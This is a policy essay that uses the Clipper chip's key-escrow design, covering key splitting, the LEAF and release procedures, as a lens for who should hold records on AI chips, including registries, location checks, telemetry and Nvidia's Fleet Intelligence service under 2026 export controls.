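# Key escrow and the Clipper chip as lessons for holding AI chip records in escrow

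## Key escrow, exceptional access and records of AI chips

In key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key and releases it under stated conditions. The best-known attempt is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government proposed in 1993. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with a court order could decrypt a suspect's calls. Few people bought the chip, security researchers criticized the plan, and the government dropped it within the decade.

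Governments want to know where AI chips are and what they are doing, so somebody has to keep records of both. This raises a custody problem similar to the one Clipper faced with telephone keys. One answer is to divide the records, or the key to them, among several bodies so that none can read the data alone, which is close to what Clipper did.

### Encryption and the spare key

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. It uses an algorithm, which is a procedure that any number of people can share, and a key, a long number that the correspondents keep secret. Symmetric encryption, the usual kind for calls and stored files, uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The key that encrypts a single call or message is its session key.

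An eavesdropper who has the ciphertext and knows the algorithm still needs the key. If the algorithm has no shortcut, the eavesdropper has to try keys one after another, which takes longer when the key is longer. The Data Encryption Standard, then the US government's cipher for unclassified data, had 56-bit keys, while Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, had 80-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack had about 17 million times as many.

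This arithmetic doesn't matter to someone who holds a copy of the key. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996), a study of US encryption policy, objected to the common belief that this makes escrowed encryption weak. The schemes proposed up to then aimed for very strong secrecy against outsiders and none against anyone with authorised access. The objection is mathematically right, but secrecy that used to depend on the size of the key now also depends on the people, buildings and procedures that guard the copy, and most of the argument about escrow has been about those.

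The word "escrow" comes from property and finance, where a deed or a sum of money goes to an independent agent, who hands it over once certain conditions hold. In the National Research Council's description, the parties supply the rules and can see how the process works, while the agent has no stake in the outcome and is legally liable for mistakes. Few people had used the term in cryptography before the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), which announced Clipper together with a "key-escrow" system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department body that became one of the two escrow agents, then adopted a dictionary definition. Under NIST's technical standard for Clipper, the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the agents give their parts of a key to a "grantee", for example a police officer, only after the grantee has shown legal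 authority for the wiretap.

Clipper's key escrow only loosely resembled the escrow used in a house sale. The owner of a Clipper telephone did not deposit the key, which went into escrow when the chip was made. The owner could read the rules but not change them, and would learn only afterwards that the agents had released a key. Both agents also belonged to the same government as the federal police who would request keys. Escrow works in a property sale because the agent is neutral between the two sides, and it is not obvious who could be neutral between, say, a data centre in Malaysia and the US Commerce Department.

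Escrow in Clipper was a means of providing exceptional access. The National Research Council used that phrase for cases in which an authorised party needs, and can get, the plaintext of encrypted data in a way that the original exchange did not provide for. The party might be a government with a court order, an employer who needs a file that an absent employee encrypted, or a user who has lost a key. Employers and users can choose to arrange a backup key, so the dispute has been about governments. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the fullest statement of the case against exceptional access systems, uses the phrase for government access. Here, too, it means a built-in way for a government to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation.

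Clinton administration officials told Congress and others that they saw three options. They could do nothing, and let strong encryption weaken the wiretapping powers that Congress had granted in 1968. They could promote weak encryption, which would leave businesses and private citizens exposed. Or they could promote strong encryption with escrow, and hope that a good escrowed product would shrink the market for products without it. They chose escrow, as a voluntary programme. The plan depended heavily on that hope about the market, because nothing obliged criminals, or anyone else, to buy the chip.

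The White House announced Clipper on 16 April 1993, and NIST published the standard on 9 February 1994. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2011) writes that the government gave up at the end of the 1990s. Abelson and colleagues, in a report released on 6 July 2015, say it gave up in 2000. NIST formally withdrew the standard on 19 October 2015.

### AI chips and why governments want records of them

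An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor built for AI calculations. Many are graphics processors (GPUs), which researchers began using for AI in earnest around 2010 to 2012. Large-scale training often takes thousands of them, wired into one cluster in a building that draws a great deal of power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes computing power an unusually good place for governments to intervene. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold, inspectors can count and only a handful of companies can make.

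Export control is the most pressing reason to keep track of AI chips. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but how well the restriction works depends on how much the seller knows about where a chip goes after delivery. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, shows the difficulty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling, and that the department put it on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, only in November 2026. Megaspeed allegedly helped to supply restricted chips to China. A reliable record of each chip's location would have helped greatly to prove or disprove that allegation.

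Location alone is not enough, though, because companies can use chips remotely. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026), and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, responded with a rule on remote access in November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop anyone from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

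According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), that rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers chips that are already installed, so a data centre that later starts to serve such a customer needs a new authorisation. Location checks cannot detect this change because the chips have not moved. Detecting it requires knowing who is using the chips, so BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, including who owns those customers.

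Governments may also want to know about large training runs, whoever carries them out. Training is the stage of AI development that uses the most computing power, so a regulator who can monitor the large clusters has some idea of who could build the most capable models. Sastry and colleagues discuss compulsory reports from cloud providers and developers on the computing power they use for training, an international registry of AI chips, and ways to monitor what chips are running without exposing private details. They do not all favour these measures. They also point out that some specialised systems could be dangerous even with little computing power, and monitoring large clusters would miss those.

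Put together, these aims call for several sorts of data:

- a chip registry, meaning a list of individual chips with their owners and sites;
- location checks on those chips;
- telemetry, the measurements that a chip or its server sends out automatically, such as how busy it is, how much power it draws and what errors occur;
- workload records, which describe the computing jobs that chips have run.

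The term "chip records" covers all four. Private parties already hold some of these records, and more are coming. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a bill requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips was on course to pass as part of the annual defence act.

### Why the records are sensitive

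A single entry in a chip registry reveals very little, since a large data centre is hard to hide and its owner may well have advertised it. But a full registry would show a competitor how fast a company is expanding and where. Telemetry could show when a long training run began and stopped, which would come close to revealing the company's product schedule. Customer records show who rents from whom. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the main risks of governing AI through chips, along with threats to personal privacy and the concentration of power in whoever does the governing.

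For a state, the same data reveal its computing capacity and the buildings an enemy would want to spy on or disable. Buyer states are already wary of foreign control over their chips. China's internet regulator demanded documents from Nvidia about a backdoor it believed was in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for Chinese data centres within the limits of US export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the company flatly denied this. Whether or not the suspicion had any basis, it suggests that a foreign buyer asked to join a record-keeping scheme may assume that a monitoring feature does more than its makers admit.

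In Nvidia's denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company's security chief called the Clipper chip a policy and technical failure and used it to argue against built-in controls on AI chips. Nvidia sells these chips, so it has an obvious interest in the debate. The post mainly opposed kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and a registry cannot do that. The comparison with Clipper may therefore hold for some chip controls and not others, so it has to be checked part by part.

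A thief who stole a Clipper key still had to intercept calls before the key was of any use. Chip records contain the information itself, so if a holder (any body that keeps chip records, or a share of the key to them) stores them in readable form, a thief needs only one break-in. That is a reason to encrypt the records and give each holder only a share of the key, which makes the system very similar to key escrow.

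The other difference is that some uses of chip records will have to be routine. The National Research Council chose the word "exceptional" as the opposite of "routine", and US courts in those years authorised only about 1,000 wiretaps annually. An export-control agency that consulted its location data so rarely would catch few smugglers. A custody scheme built for rare, court-ordered access may therefore suit routine uses badly.

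### Two ways to fail

Separating technical failures from political ones helps show which of Clipper's failures would return if several bodies shared custody of chip records. A failure is technical when the mechanism does not work or creates a new weakness, and political when people refuse to use the mechanism or do not trust its keepers, even if it works.

Clipper had two separate technical problems, which later accounts tend to blur. Users could defeat the government's access, and a thief or corrupt insider could get into the store of escrowed keys. NVIDIA describes the chip's flaws as ones that could let malicious parties tamper with the software. But the flaw that Blaze found in 1994, which put Clipper on the front page of the *New York Times*, let the user of an escrowed device keep the strong cipher while making the government's access useless. It did not make anyone's calls easier for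 a stranger to read. Similarly, an operator's AI chips could report a false location, and more secure storage for the records would not prevent that. Protecting the stored records from thieves and corrupt insiders requires separate remedies.

Blaze did not think that his discovery killed Clipper. He thought key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder mechanism, because the growing database of keys was such an attractive target and because the scheme required special hardware just as encryption in software was becoming almost free. The database is a technical objection, but the cost of the hardware is a political one, even though engineers raised it, because it gave buyers a reason to refuse.

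The US government kept the Skipjack cipher secret but invited outside experts with security clearances to examine it. They found no shortcut that would make it much easier to break, though the National Research Council describes their review as limited by time and resources. The review was decent evidence that the cipher was strong, but it did little to reassure people who asked why they should trust an unpublished algorithm from the National Security Agency, the government's eavesdropping service.

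The two kinds of failure have different remedies. Better engineering can sometimes fix a technical failure, and dividing a key among more holders makes theft harder. Whether it makes anyone more willing to take part depends on who the holders are. Someone who distrusted the US government in 1993 had no reason to trust it more because two of its departments each held half of a key. A foreign chip buyer today might feel the same about two American agencies, or about an American agency and an American chipmaker.

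Anyone who designs or judges such a scheme faces these problems as a series of decisions. After explaining how Clipper worked, the following sections take those decisions in order: which records to keep, whether to build an access system for them at all, how to make sure a chip's reports are true, how to divide custody, when the holders may release anything, and what would lead vendors, operators and foreign buyers to accept the arrangement.

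## How the Clipper chip split, stored and released keys

A Clipper chip encrypted a telephone call and sent an encrypted copy of the call's key down the same line. Police who intercepted the call could decrypt that copy only with a secret key built into the chip, and to get the secret key they had to go to both escrow agents, NIST and the Treasury.

NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) leaves out much of how the system worked, because the cipher and the method of encrypting the key were secret. Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid gave a much fuller account in *Key Escrowing Today* (September 1994). Smid managed the programme at NIST, and Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed it for the government as an outside expert. They list many safeguards but say they are not assessing how well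 those would work.

### What each chip contained

VLSI Technology manufactured the chips and a company called Mykotronx programmed them. Programming gave each chip, along with some control software, three numbers:

- an identifier of 32 bits, which served as the chip's serial number;
- a unit key of 80 bits, secret and different in every chip;
- a family key of 80 bits, also secret but the same in all the chips that had to communicate with one another.

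The chip's memory could be written only once, so these numbers were permanent. The chip also contained the Skipjack cipher, which scrambled data in 64-bit blocks, using 32 rounds for each block. According to *Clipper Chip Technology*, an unsigned fact sheet dated 30 April 1993, the National Security Agency (NSA) began designing the cipher in 1985 and finished evaluating it in 1990.

However strong Skipjack was, the government had reason to keep it secret because anyone who knew the cipher could have built a telephone that used it without escrow. Someone who also knew the family key and the method for encrypting session keys could have built one that exchanged calls with genuine Clipper telephones. The cipher therefore had to stay inside hardware that was difficult to take apart. The NSA published it only on 24 June 1998, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*.

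The fact sheet said the chip would resist reverse engineering by a very sophisticated and well-funded adversary. But NIST cited estimates that a specialised laboratory could do it in one to four years for $1 million to $4 million, which a foreign intelligence service could easily have afforded. Opening one chip would have exposed only that chip's unit key, but it would also have exposed the family key, which every chip shared.

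### Making a key and splitting it

Staff created the unit keys in batches, in a vault at Mykotronx. Before each session, each escrow agent used a smart card attached to a PC to generate two random values, a random seed and a key number. The card's generator mixed whatever the officer typed with the timing of the keystrokes and the time of day. The seed went into making the unit keys, and the key number was used later to encrypt the components. The agents' officers carried the values to the vault on floppy disks in numbered, tamper-evident packages. At least one officer from each agent had to stay in the vault throughout. If one of them needed to step out, everyone left, and both officers had to return to unlock the door.

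The officers loaded both seeds into a single workstation and typed in some arbitrary characters. From these inputs the workstation produced a long stream of 80-bit values and took them two at a time. It used one value of each pair as a chip's unit key and the other as the first component, then combined the two to get the second component.

It combined them with an operation called exclusive or, usually written XOR, which compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. XOR is its own inverse, so combining the two components gives back the unit key. Here is the whole procedure with 8 bits instead of 80:

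| Value | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Unit key | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| Component A (random) | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Component B (unit key XOR A) | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| A XOR B | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |

Suppose a thief steals component A, which is 01101100. If the unit key were 00000000, component B would have to be 01101100. If the unit key were 11111111, B would have to be 10010011. Each of the 256 possible unit keys goes with one possible B, and the thief knows nothing about B, so every unit key is still as likely as it was before the theft. Someone who stole only B would also learn nothing about the key, because A was random. The real components are 80 bits long, so there are 2^80 possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10^24, and one component rules out none of them.

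Each component was as long as the key, although people often called the components halves. Cutting the key in half would have been much less secure, because an agent who knew 40 of the 80 bits would have had only 2^40 keys left to try. The old Data Encryption Standard had 65,536 times as many possible keys.

This protection depended on the values being random, because anyone who could predict the generator's output would have had both components without stealing either. *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993) described a design with this weakness a few days after the White House announcement. A laptop would encrypt a chip's serial number with one agent's seed, decrypt the result with the other agent's seed and encrypt it again with the first agent's. It would do this three times, with different padding each time, to produce 192 bits. The first 80 became one component, the next 80 became the other,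 and the laptop discarded the rest. Anyone who had both seeds could therefore use the serial numbers to recompute the unit key of every chip in the batch, which held about 300. By 1994 the officers' typing was also an input, so the seeds were no longer enough to recompute the keys.

At a commenter's request, NIST added a rule to the standard that each key component "shall be independently generated and stored by an escrow agent". In practice, however, one workstation generated both components and the complete unit key, and the agents contributed only random input. Another commenter doubted that the chip itself enforced control by two parties. NIST conceded that this had not been an original design criterion and that it was relying on administrative rules instead.

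Splitting a unit key therefore protected it only in storage. The complete key also existed on the workstation in the vault, inside the chip for as long as the chip lasted and, during a wiretap, in the machine that decrypted the calls. A custody scheme for chip records would have a similar gap, because a data centre can read its own telemetry before anybody encrypts it and splits the key.

### Storage

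A programming device wrote the numbers into about 120 chips an hour. *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994) records that the agents had escrowed keys for 17,000 chips by March 1994. At that rate, officers from both agents must have spent about 140 hours in the vault for the programming alone.

Before the components left the vault, the workstation encrypted them with another key, made from the two agents' key numbers, so neither agent could read even its own component. The workstation wrote each agent's encrypted components to four identical floppy disks, and two officers from each agent took two disks each back to their offices. They put two copies in the agent's main storage site and two in a backup site, in safes that only two people together could open. The officers also ran a program to erase the keys from the workstation and locked its hard disks in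 a safe in the vault.

The copies mattered because a key split by XOR can be rebuilt only from both components. If either agent had permanently lost a component, the government could not have used escrow to decrypt that chip's calls.

A burglar who emptied one agent's safes would have obtained only encrypted key components and a set of key numbers, which were useless on their own. Robbing both agents would have yielded the components of every unit key, but the burglar would still have needed Skipjack to decrypt them and the family key to use them. The FBI had warned about the risk of holding such keys in a briefing that its director sent to the National Security Council in February 1993 (Sessions 1993). The briefing said that the list of chip keys would give access to every Clipper device. Outsiders could listen in if a thief copied the list, and the police would be unable to do so if the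 government lost it.

The family key was also split between two family key agents, but they guarded it less well. When production began, one copy of each component went to the vault by overnight mail, and a family key officer carried another. Both components were then kept there in the same locked box. The box was inside a safe that the escrow officers had to open together, but the family key agents had given control of the box's lock to a representative of the programming facility.

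### A call between two Clipper telephones

Both people on an encrypted call needed an AT&T telephone security device, which plugged in between the handset and the base of an ordinary telephone. When one of them pressed a button, the two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key without using the Clipper chip. They used a public-key method, in which each side sends the other a public value and both then compute the same secret, so the session key never travels down the line.

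Each device then gave the session key to its chip, which built a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. The chip encrypted the session key with its unit key, added its identifier and a checksum called the escrow authenticator, and encrypted the whole block with the family key.

| Field in the LEAF | Length | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Lets someone with the unit key decrypt the call |
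| Identifier | 32 bits | Shows whose key components to ask for |
| Escrow authenticator | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip detect a false or damaged LEAF |
| Whole LEAF, encrypted with the family key | 128 bits | |

Denning and Smid, Blaze, and Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996) all give these lengths. Older descriptions differ because the design was still changing. Denning's April 1993 summary describes a 30-bit serial number and no authenticator, while the fact sheet from the end of that month describes a 25-bit serial number and a 23-bit authentication pattern. Twenty-five bits can identify about 34 million chips, and 32 bits more than four billion. But the LEAF stayed at 128 bits, so the seven bits added to the identifier were taken from the authenticator, leaving it with 128 times fewer possible values. The flaw that Blaze found resulted from the authenticator's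 short length.

The sending chip transmitted the LEAF with an initialization vector, a starting value that the two chips needed to synchronise their encryption. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a LEAF that it accepted as valid. It had the session key and the initialization vector, so it could check that the authenticator matched them. It could not check the encrypted session key, which the police would need, because it did not have the sending chip's unit key. When Blaze tested a card that used the same escrow mechanism, the card rejected any LEAF in which he had changed a single bit and any LEAF from an earlier session key.

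Each telephone sent its own LEAF, but both used the same session key, so the unit key of either chip was enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation. NIST had made a shared key compulsory after a commenter raised the matter. If each direction had used a different key, the police would have heard only one side unless they had a court order for both people.

### A wiretap

Denning and Smid describe the recovery of a key as it worked in mid-1994:

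1. The police took their court order to the telephone company, which routed the suspect's calls to a government monitoring site.
2. If the calls seemed to be encrypted, the police fed them into a decrypt processor, a PC with a special circuit board that would not start without a physical key. Representatives of the two family key agents had to load the family key into it first, each bringing one component.
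3. The processor opened the LEAFs with the family key and displayed the identifiers of the chips at both ends.
4. The police sent the identifier of the suspect's chip to NIST and the Treasury, with a certificate of their legal authority and the serial number of their decrypt processor.
5. At each agent, two officers opened a safe, copied the chip's encrypted component onto a separate disk and logged what they had done. They then carried this disk by hand to the monitoring site, along with a disk that held their agent's key number.
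6. The officers checked the processor's serial number, loaded their disks and typed in the date on which the wiretap would expire. The processor combined the key numbers, decrypted both components and XORed them to get the unit key. The officers destroyed the disks that held the components and took the key numbers home.
7. From then on, the processor could use the unit key to recover the session key from the LEAF of each call, and the session key to decrypt the call itself. It could also decrypt recordings made since the start of the wiretap.

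Under the April 1993 plan, the agents would have sent their components by secure fax. Carrying them on disks took longer, but the components were combined only inside the processor, and no officer had to see one.

The police learned the chips' identifiers before either escrow agent knew of the case. Anyone with the family key and a tap on the line could therefore tell which chips were calling each other. The escrow agents protected only the contents of calls. A design for AI chips could not copy this arrangement, because a chip's identity and location are often what its owner wants to keep private.

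### Who did what

Schneier lists the roles of the five government bodies, and Denning and Smid add some detail.

| Body | Main role | Other role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department | Sponsored the system, wrote the release procedures and was to audit releases | Family key agent |
| NIST | Managed the programme | Escrow agent |
| FBI | First police user of the decrypt processor | Family key agent |
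| Treasury (Automated Systems Division) | Escrow agent | None |
| NSA | Designed Skipjack and developed the system | None |

The FBI is part of the Justice Department, so a single department held both components of the family key and was also the first user of decrypted calls. The separation was better for the unit keys. The escrow officers watched the chips being programmed but could not program them, and they had no decrypt processor. The weak point was that the programme manager worked for NIST, one of the two escrow agents he was supposed to oversee, and officers who found signs of tampering with a disk had to report it to him. The rules did bar him from the components unless an escrow officer was present.

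Both escrow agents were in the executive branch, and Schneier invited his readers to work out what threats this created. Two offices under the same president give decent protection only against a corrupt official in one of them. Denning had written in April 1993 that one or both agents might be independent of the government, and by June 1994 the Vice-President had asked for a review of other candidates.

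### What a release exposed

A court order covered one investigation and expired on a set date, but the unit key that the police obtained under it was permanent. A commenter pointed out to NIST that anyone with the key could decrypt everything the chip had encrypted or ever would, and that there were technical means to prevent this. NIST replied that the first version of the chip had no such controls, that later versions could have them, and that administrative control of the keys was outside the scope of the standard.

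The time limit therefore depended on procedure. When the wiretap ended, a police officer commanded the decrypt processor to erase the unit key, and each escrow agent received a confirmation. If no confirmation came, the agents had to alert the Justice Department. This would have revealed that an officer had forgotten to erase the key, but not that someone had copied it beforehand, although the processor's limited commands were meant to make copying difficult. The telephone's owner couldn't change the key, because the chip's memory could store a key only once, so the only remedy was a new device.

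It was mathematically possible for the agents to hand over less. They could have combined their components in their own machine, decrypted the session key for a single call and given the police only that key. But they would have had to take part in every call of every wiretap, which was hardly practical with floppy disks and couriers. Computers could now do this work in moments, so whoever designs custody for chip records can choose whether to give an investigator a lasting key to everything recorded about a chip or only the entry the investigation calls for.

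### Safeguards on paper and in operation

The FBI said in a February 1993 briefing that the escrow procedures had to be flawless and that people had to believe they were. The government started making chips well before it had most of those procedures. Two weeks after the White House announcement, the fact sheet said that the design of the escrow management system was incomplete. NIST appointed a programme manager in August 1993, and Mykotronx programmed the first chip in October. The public did not learn who the escrow agents were, or on what terms they would release keys, until 4 February 1994, when the Department of Justice published *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements*.

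The standard took effect on 11 March 1994. Denning and Smid's account lets readers compare what existed then with what came in May and what the government still planned.

| Safeguard | March 1994 | From May 1994 | Planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage of components | Encrypted, on floppy disks in double-locked safes | The same | On dedicated workstations with access controls |
| Delivery to the police | No working procedure | Officers carry disks by hand | Encrypted electronic transfer |
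| Decrypt processor | None | One prototype | Improved model, safe for users without security clearance |
| Erasing the unit key | No processor to erase it from | Police officer gives a command | Automatic when the wiretap expires |
| Logs | Mostly manual | Mostly manual | Automatic |

The Attorney General's February procedures set out who could request a key component and on what authority, but the practical steps for getting one out of a safe and into a decrypt processor came only in May. On 3 May, Denning told a House subcommittee that the system had "extensive safeguards" against unauthorised use of keys (*Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation*, 1994). This was a fair description of the vault and the safes, but nobody had yet used the controls on releasing keys in a real case. By June the agents had still not released any components, and NIST said they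 would not until the system had passed an official security review.

The planned system would have reduced much of the manual work. Its designers wanted the police to be able to decrypt calls within two hours of presenting a valid certificate to both agents. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. For the 17,000 chips in escrow by March 1994, the running cost would have been about $940 per chip per year, nearly the price of the telephone device itself. The cost per chip would have fallen if more people had bought the chips.

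## Listing what is recorded about AI chips and who holds it now

Clipper's escrow agents had to protect one kind of secret, the unit key, and all unit keys were equally sensitive. Chip records vary much more. Customs agencies already have some of the information, other records would reveal a company's research plans, and some do not exist yet. A custody scheme that treated them all alike would guard some too heavily and others too lightly, so the designer's first task is to inventory them.

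*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts proposals for monitoring and controlling AI chips into 20 mechanisms. It rates each as currently deployable, near-term (engineers could build it without new research), requires R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype) or speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than tests, and took the more cautious view where published findings conflicted.

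### The four kinds of record

| Record | What it contains | Who holds it now | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registry entry | A chip's identifier, owner and site | Nobody in full; sellers, operators and customs agencies have parts | Near-term |
| Location check | A chip's identity, a time and evidence of where it was | Operators and apparently Nvidia, for some chips | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware requires R&D |
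| Telemetry | Utilisation, power, temperature, errors, software versions | Operators, and Nvidia for chips in its monitoring service | In use |
| Workload record | Customer, type of chip and hours used; in some proposals, evidence of what the job computed | Cloud companies have billing records; nobody routinely keeps the detailed kind | Billing records in use; detailed records require R&D |

A registry entry would record one chip's history from the factory to its disposal, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material. Every sale or move would add a line, so the entry would reveal who supplies whom. The registry needs an identifier that nobody can copy to another chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already have secret keys fused into them at manufacture, and some researchers have suggested using tiny physical differences between chips as fingerprints. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues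 (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide registry as part of a plan that would let governments pause large training runs. A registry is easier to set up because few factories make advanced chips. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen that could do so in 2023.

Nobody can follow a chip from Nvidia to its final user. Nvidia sells to computer makers, who build the chips into systems and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the company could see very little beyond its direct customers. He conceded that smugglers had got Nvidia chips into China, and The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes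 him as saying this happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Each seller presumably knows its own buyer. A registry would combine what the sellers know, which would make it useful to an export-control agency but also a target for theft.

A location check can be a simple visit. Nvidia sends staff to customers' sites after delivery, and it suspended shipments to Megaspeed after the customer would not let it open certain boxes. Location can also be checked electronically. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The server measures how long this took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Replies to several landmarks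 narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

If a location check is sound, it gives a region and a time but no street address. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, and a single result reveals little else. A long series of checks is more sensitive because it shows when the operator moves hardware and when a new site opens.

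Operators collect telemetry to keep their machines running. The H100 has built-in counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, and a data centre's electricity meter gives a cruder version of the same information. Researchers have trained classifiers on power draw, network traffic and chip utilisation, and these identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. According to Ansari, nobody has tested this systematically against an operator who disguises the work. Still, someone who has an honest operator's telemetry can work out part of its workload records. Strict protection for those records would therefore achieve little if detailed telemetry were kept in an ordinary database.

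Workload records come in a crude form and a detailed one. Cloud companies already record how many chips of each type a customer used, and for how long, for billing. These records leave out companies that run their own chips, and a customer can split a large job among several providers. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should produce more such records, since exporters have to know whom a foreign data centre serves. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* describes it as an interim rule that also introduces licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

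The detailed form would show what a job did. In one proposal, software on the chip would save snapshots of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at intervals and send a short fingerprint of each to a trusted server. Inspectors could later rerun parts of the training and check whether the fingerprints match. In another, a tamper-resistant meter on the chip would count its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough data centres. Even if chipmakers had started in 2026, this would take until about 2032. A custody scheme for the next few years will have to rely on billing records and customer checks.

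### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already collects chip inventories and telemetry through a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. It announced the service in December 2025 as an optional product for data centres that wanted to spot overheating, failing parts and wasted capacity. Customers would install it themselves and manage the data. In the same announcement, the company denied that its GPUs contained hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

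The service apparently went into general release in May 2026. NVIDIA still presented it as a way to keep chips efficient and reliable, and offered it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, NVIDIA said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI. It now described the service as a tool customers could use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* likewise calls it a tracking tool.

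Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs on that date. Their operators had presumably joined by choice, since Nvidia was only then announcing the requirement. The number is modest compared with the hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Nvidia says it runs in its own cloud. The requirement does not apply to American cloud companies, and the announcement did not extend it to foreign firms or governments that own chips for their own use.

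A maintenance tool had become an export-control tool in about a year. An operator who installed it in the summer to catch faulty memory had little reason to expect that its output would be used in a BIS audit. Clipper's sponsors, by contrast, announced from the start that the escrowed keys were for the police.

The operator installs the service's agent, a small program, on each server. The agent reads measurements from the GPUs, the links between them, the host computer and the network. It streams them to Nvidia's cloud, where the service compares them with the fleet's history, suggests repairs and shows the operator a dashboard. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machines and their state, which should exclude customers' names, and that it cannot change any settings. Operators can check these claims in the agent's source code, which Nvidia has published, and can also save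 sample output to a local file and read it.

Publishing the code is a large improvement on Clipper, whose cipher the government kept secret. But the published code covers only the agent that runs in the customer's building, so an operator cannot learn from it which Nvidia employees can see the data or how long the company keeps it. Nvidia does disclose that it also uses anonymous fault data from all its customers to build models that predict failures.

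Fleet Intelligence also performs attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about its identity and software. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's current firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them using certificates that trace back to Nvidia, and the agent sends the result to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares the measurements with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily, or whenever the operator requests it.

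Passing attestation is evidence that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but it does not show where the chip is. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation does not work on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. For this large class of older chips, the inventory depends on what the operator's server reports. How far to trust an attestation or a location check is a separate problem that arises no matter who keeps the records.

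Nvidia did not explain in November how the tool verifies location. According to the general-release post, the dashboard groups servers into zones by the physical or cloud location where the customer enrolled them. This sounds more like the customer's declaration than a measurement. Nvidia may have added a timing test since November, but its announcement did not mention one.

The company also left open how BIS would get the data. The operator might download a report, which the software already allows, and hand it to an inspector. BIS might instead have its own login, or Nvidia might answer BIS's requests without telling the operator. An operator that hands over the report knows exactly what BIS has seen. A BIS login or a private channel from Nvidia would be much closer to exceptional access, and a foreign operator would want to know whether either existed before installing the agent. Nvidia's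 phrase about enabling customers to verify their products suggests the downloaded report, but a phrase in a press release is weak evidence.

### One company in every role

Clipper spread its roles among several organisations, though imperfectly. Fleet Intelligence concentrates most of them in one.

| Role | Clipper | Fleet Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designs the system | NSA | Nvidia |
| Sells the product | AT&T | Nvidia, through computer makers |
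| Checks that a device is genuine | The receiving chip, using the LEAF | Nvidia's attestation service |
| Stores the sensitive data | NIST and the Treasury, one component each | Nvidia |
| Wants access | Police with legal authority | BIS |

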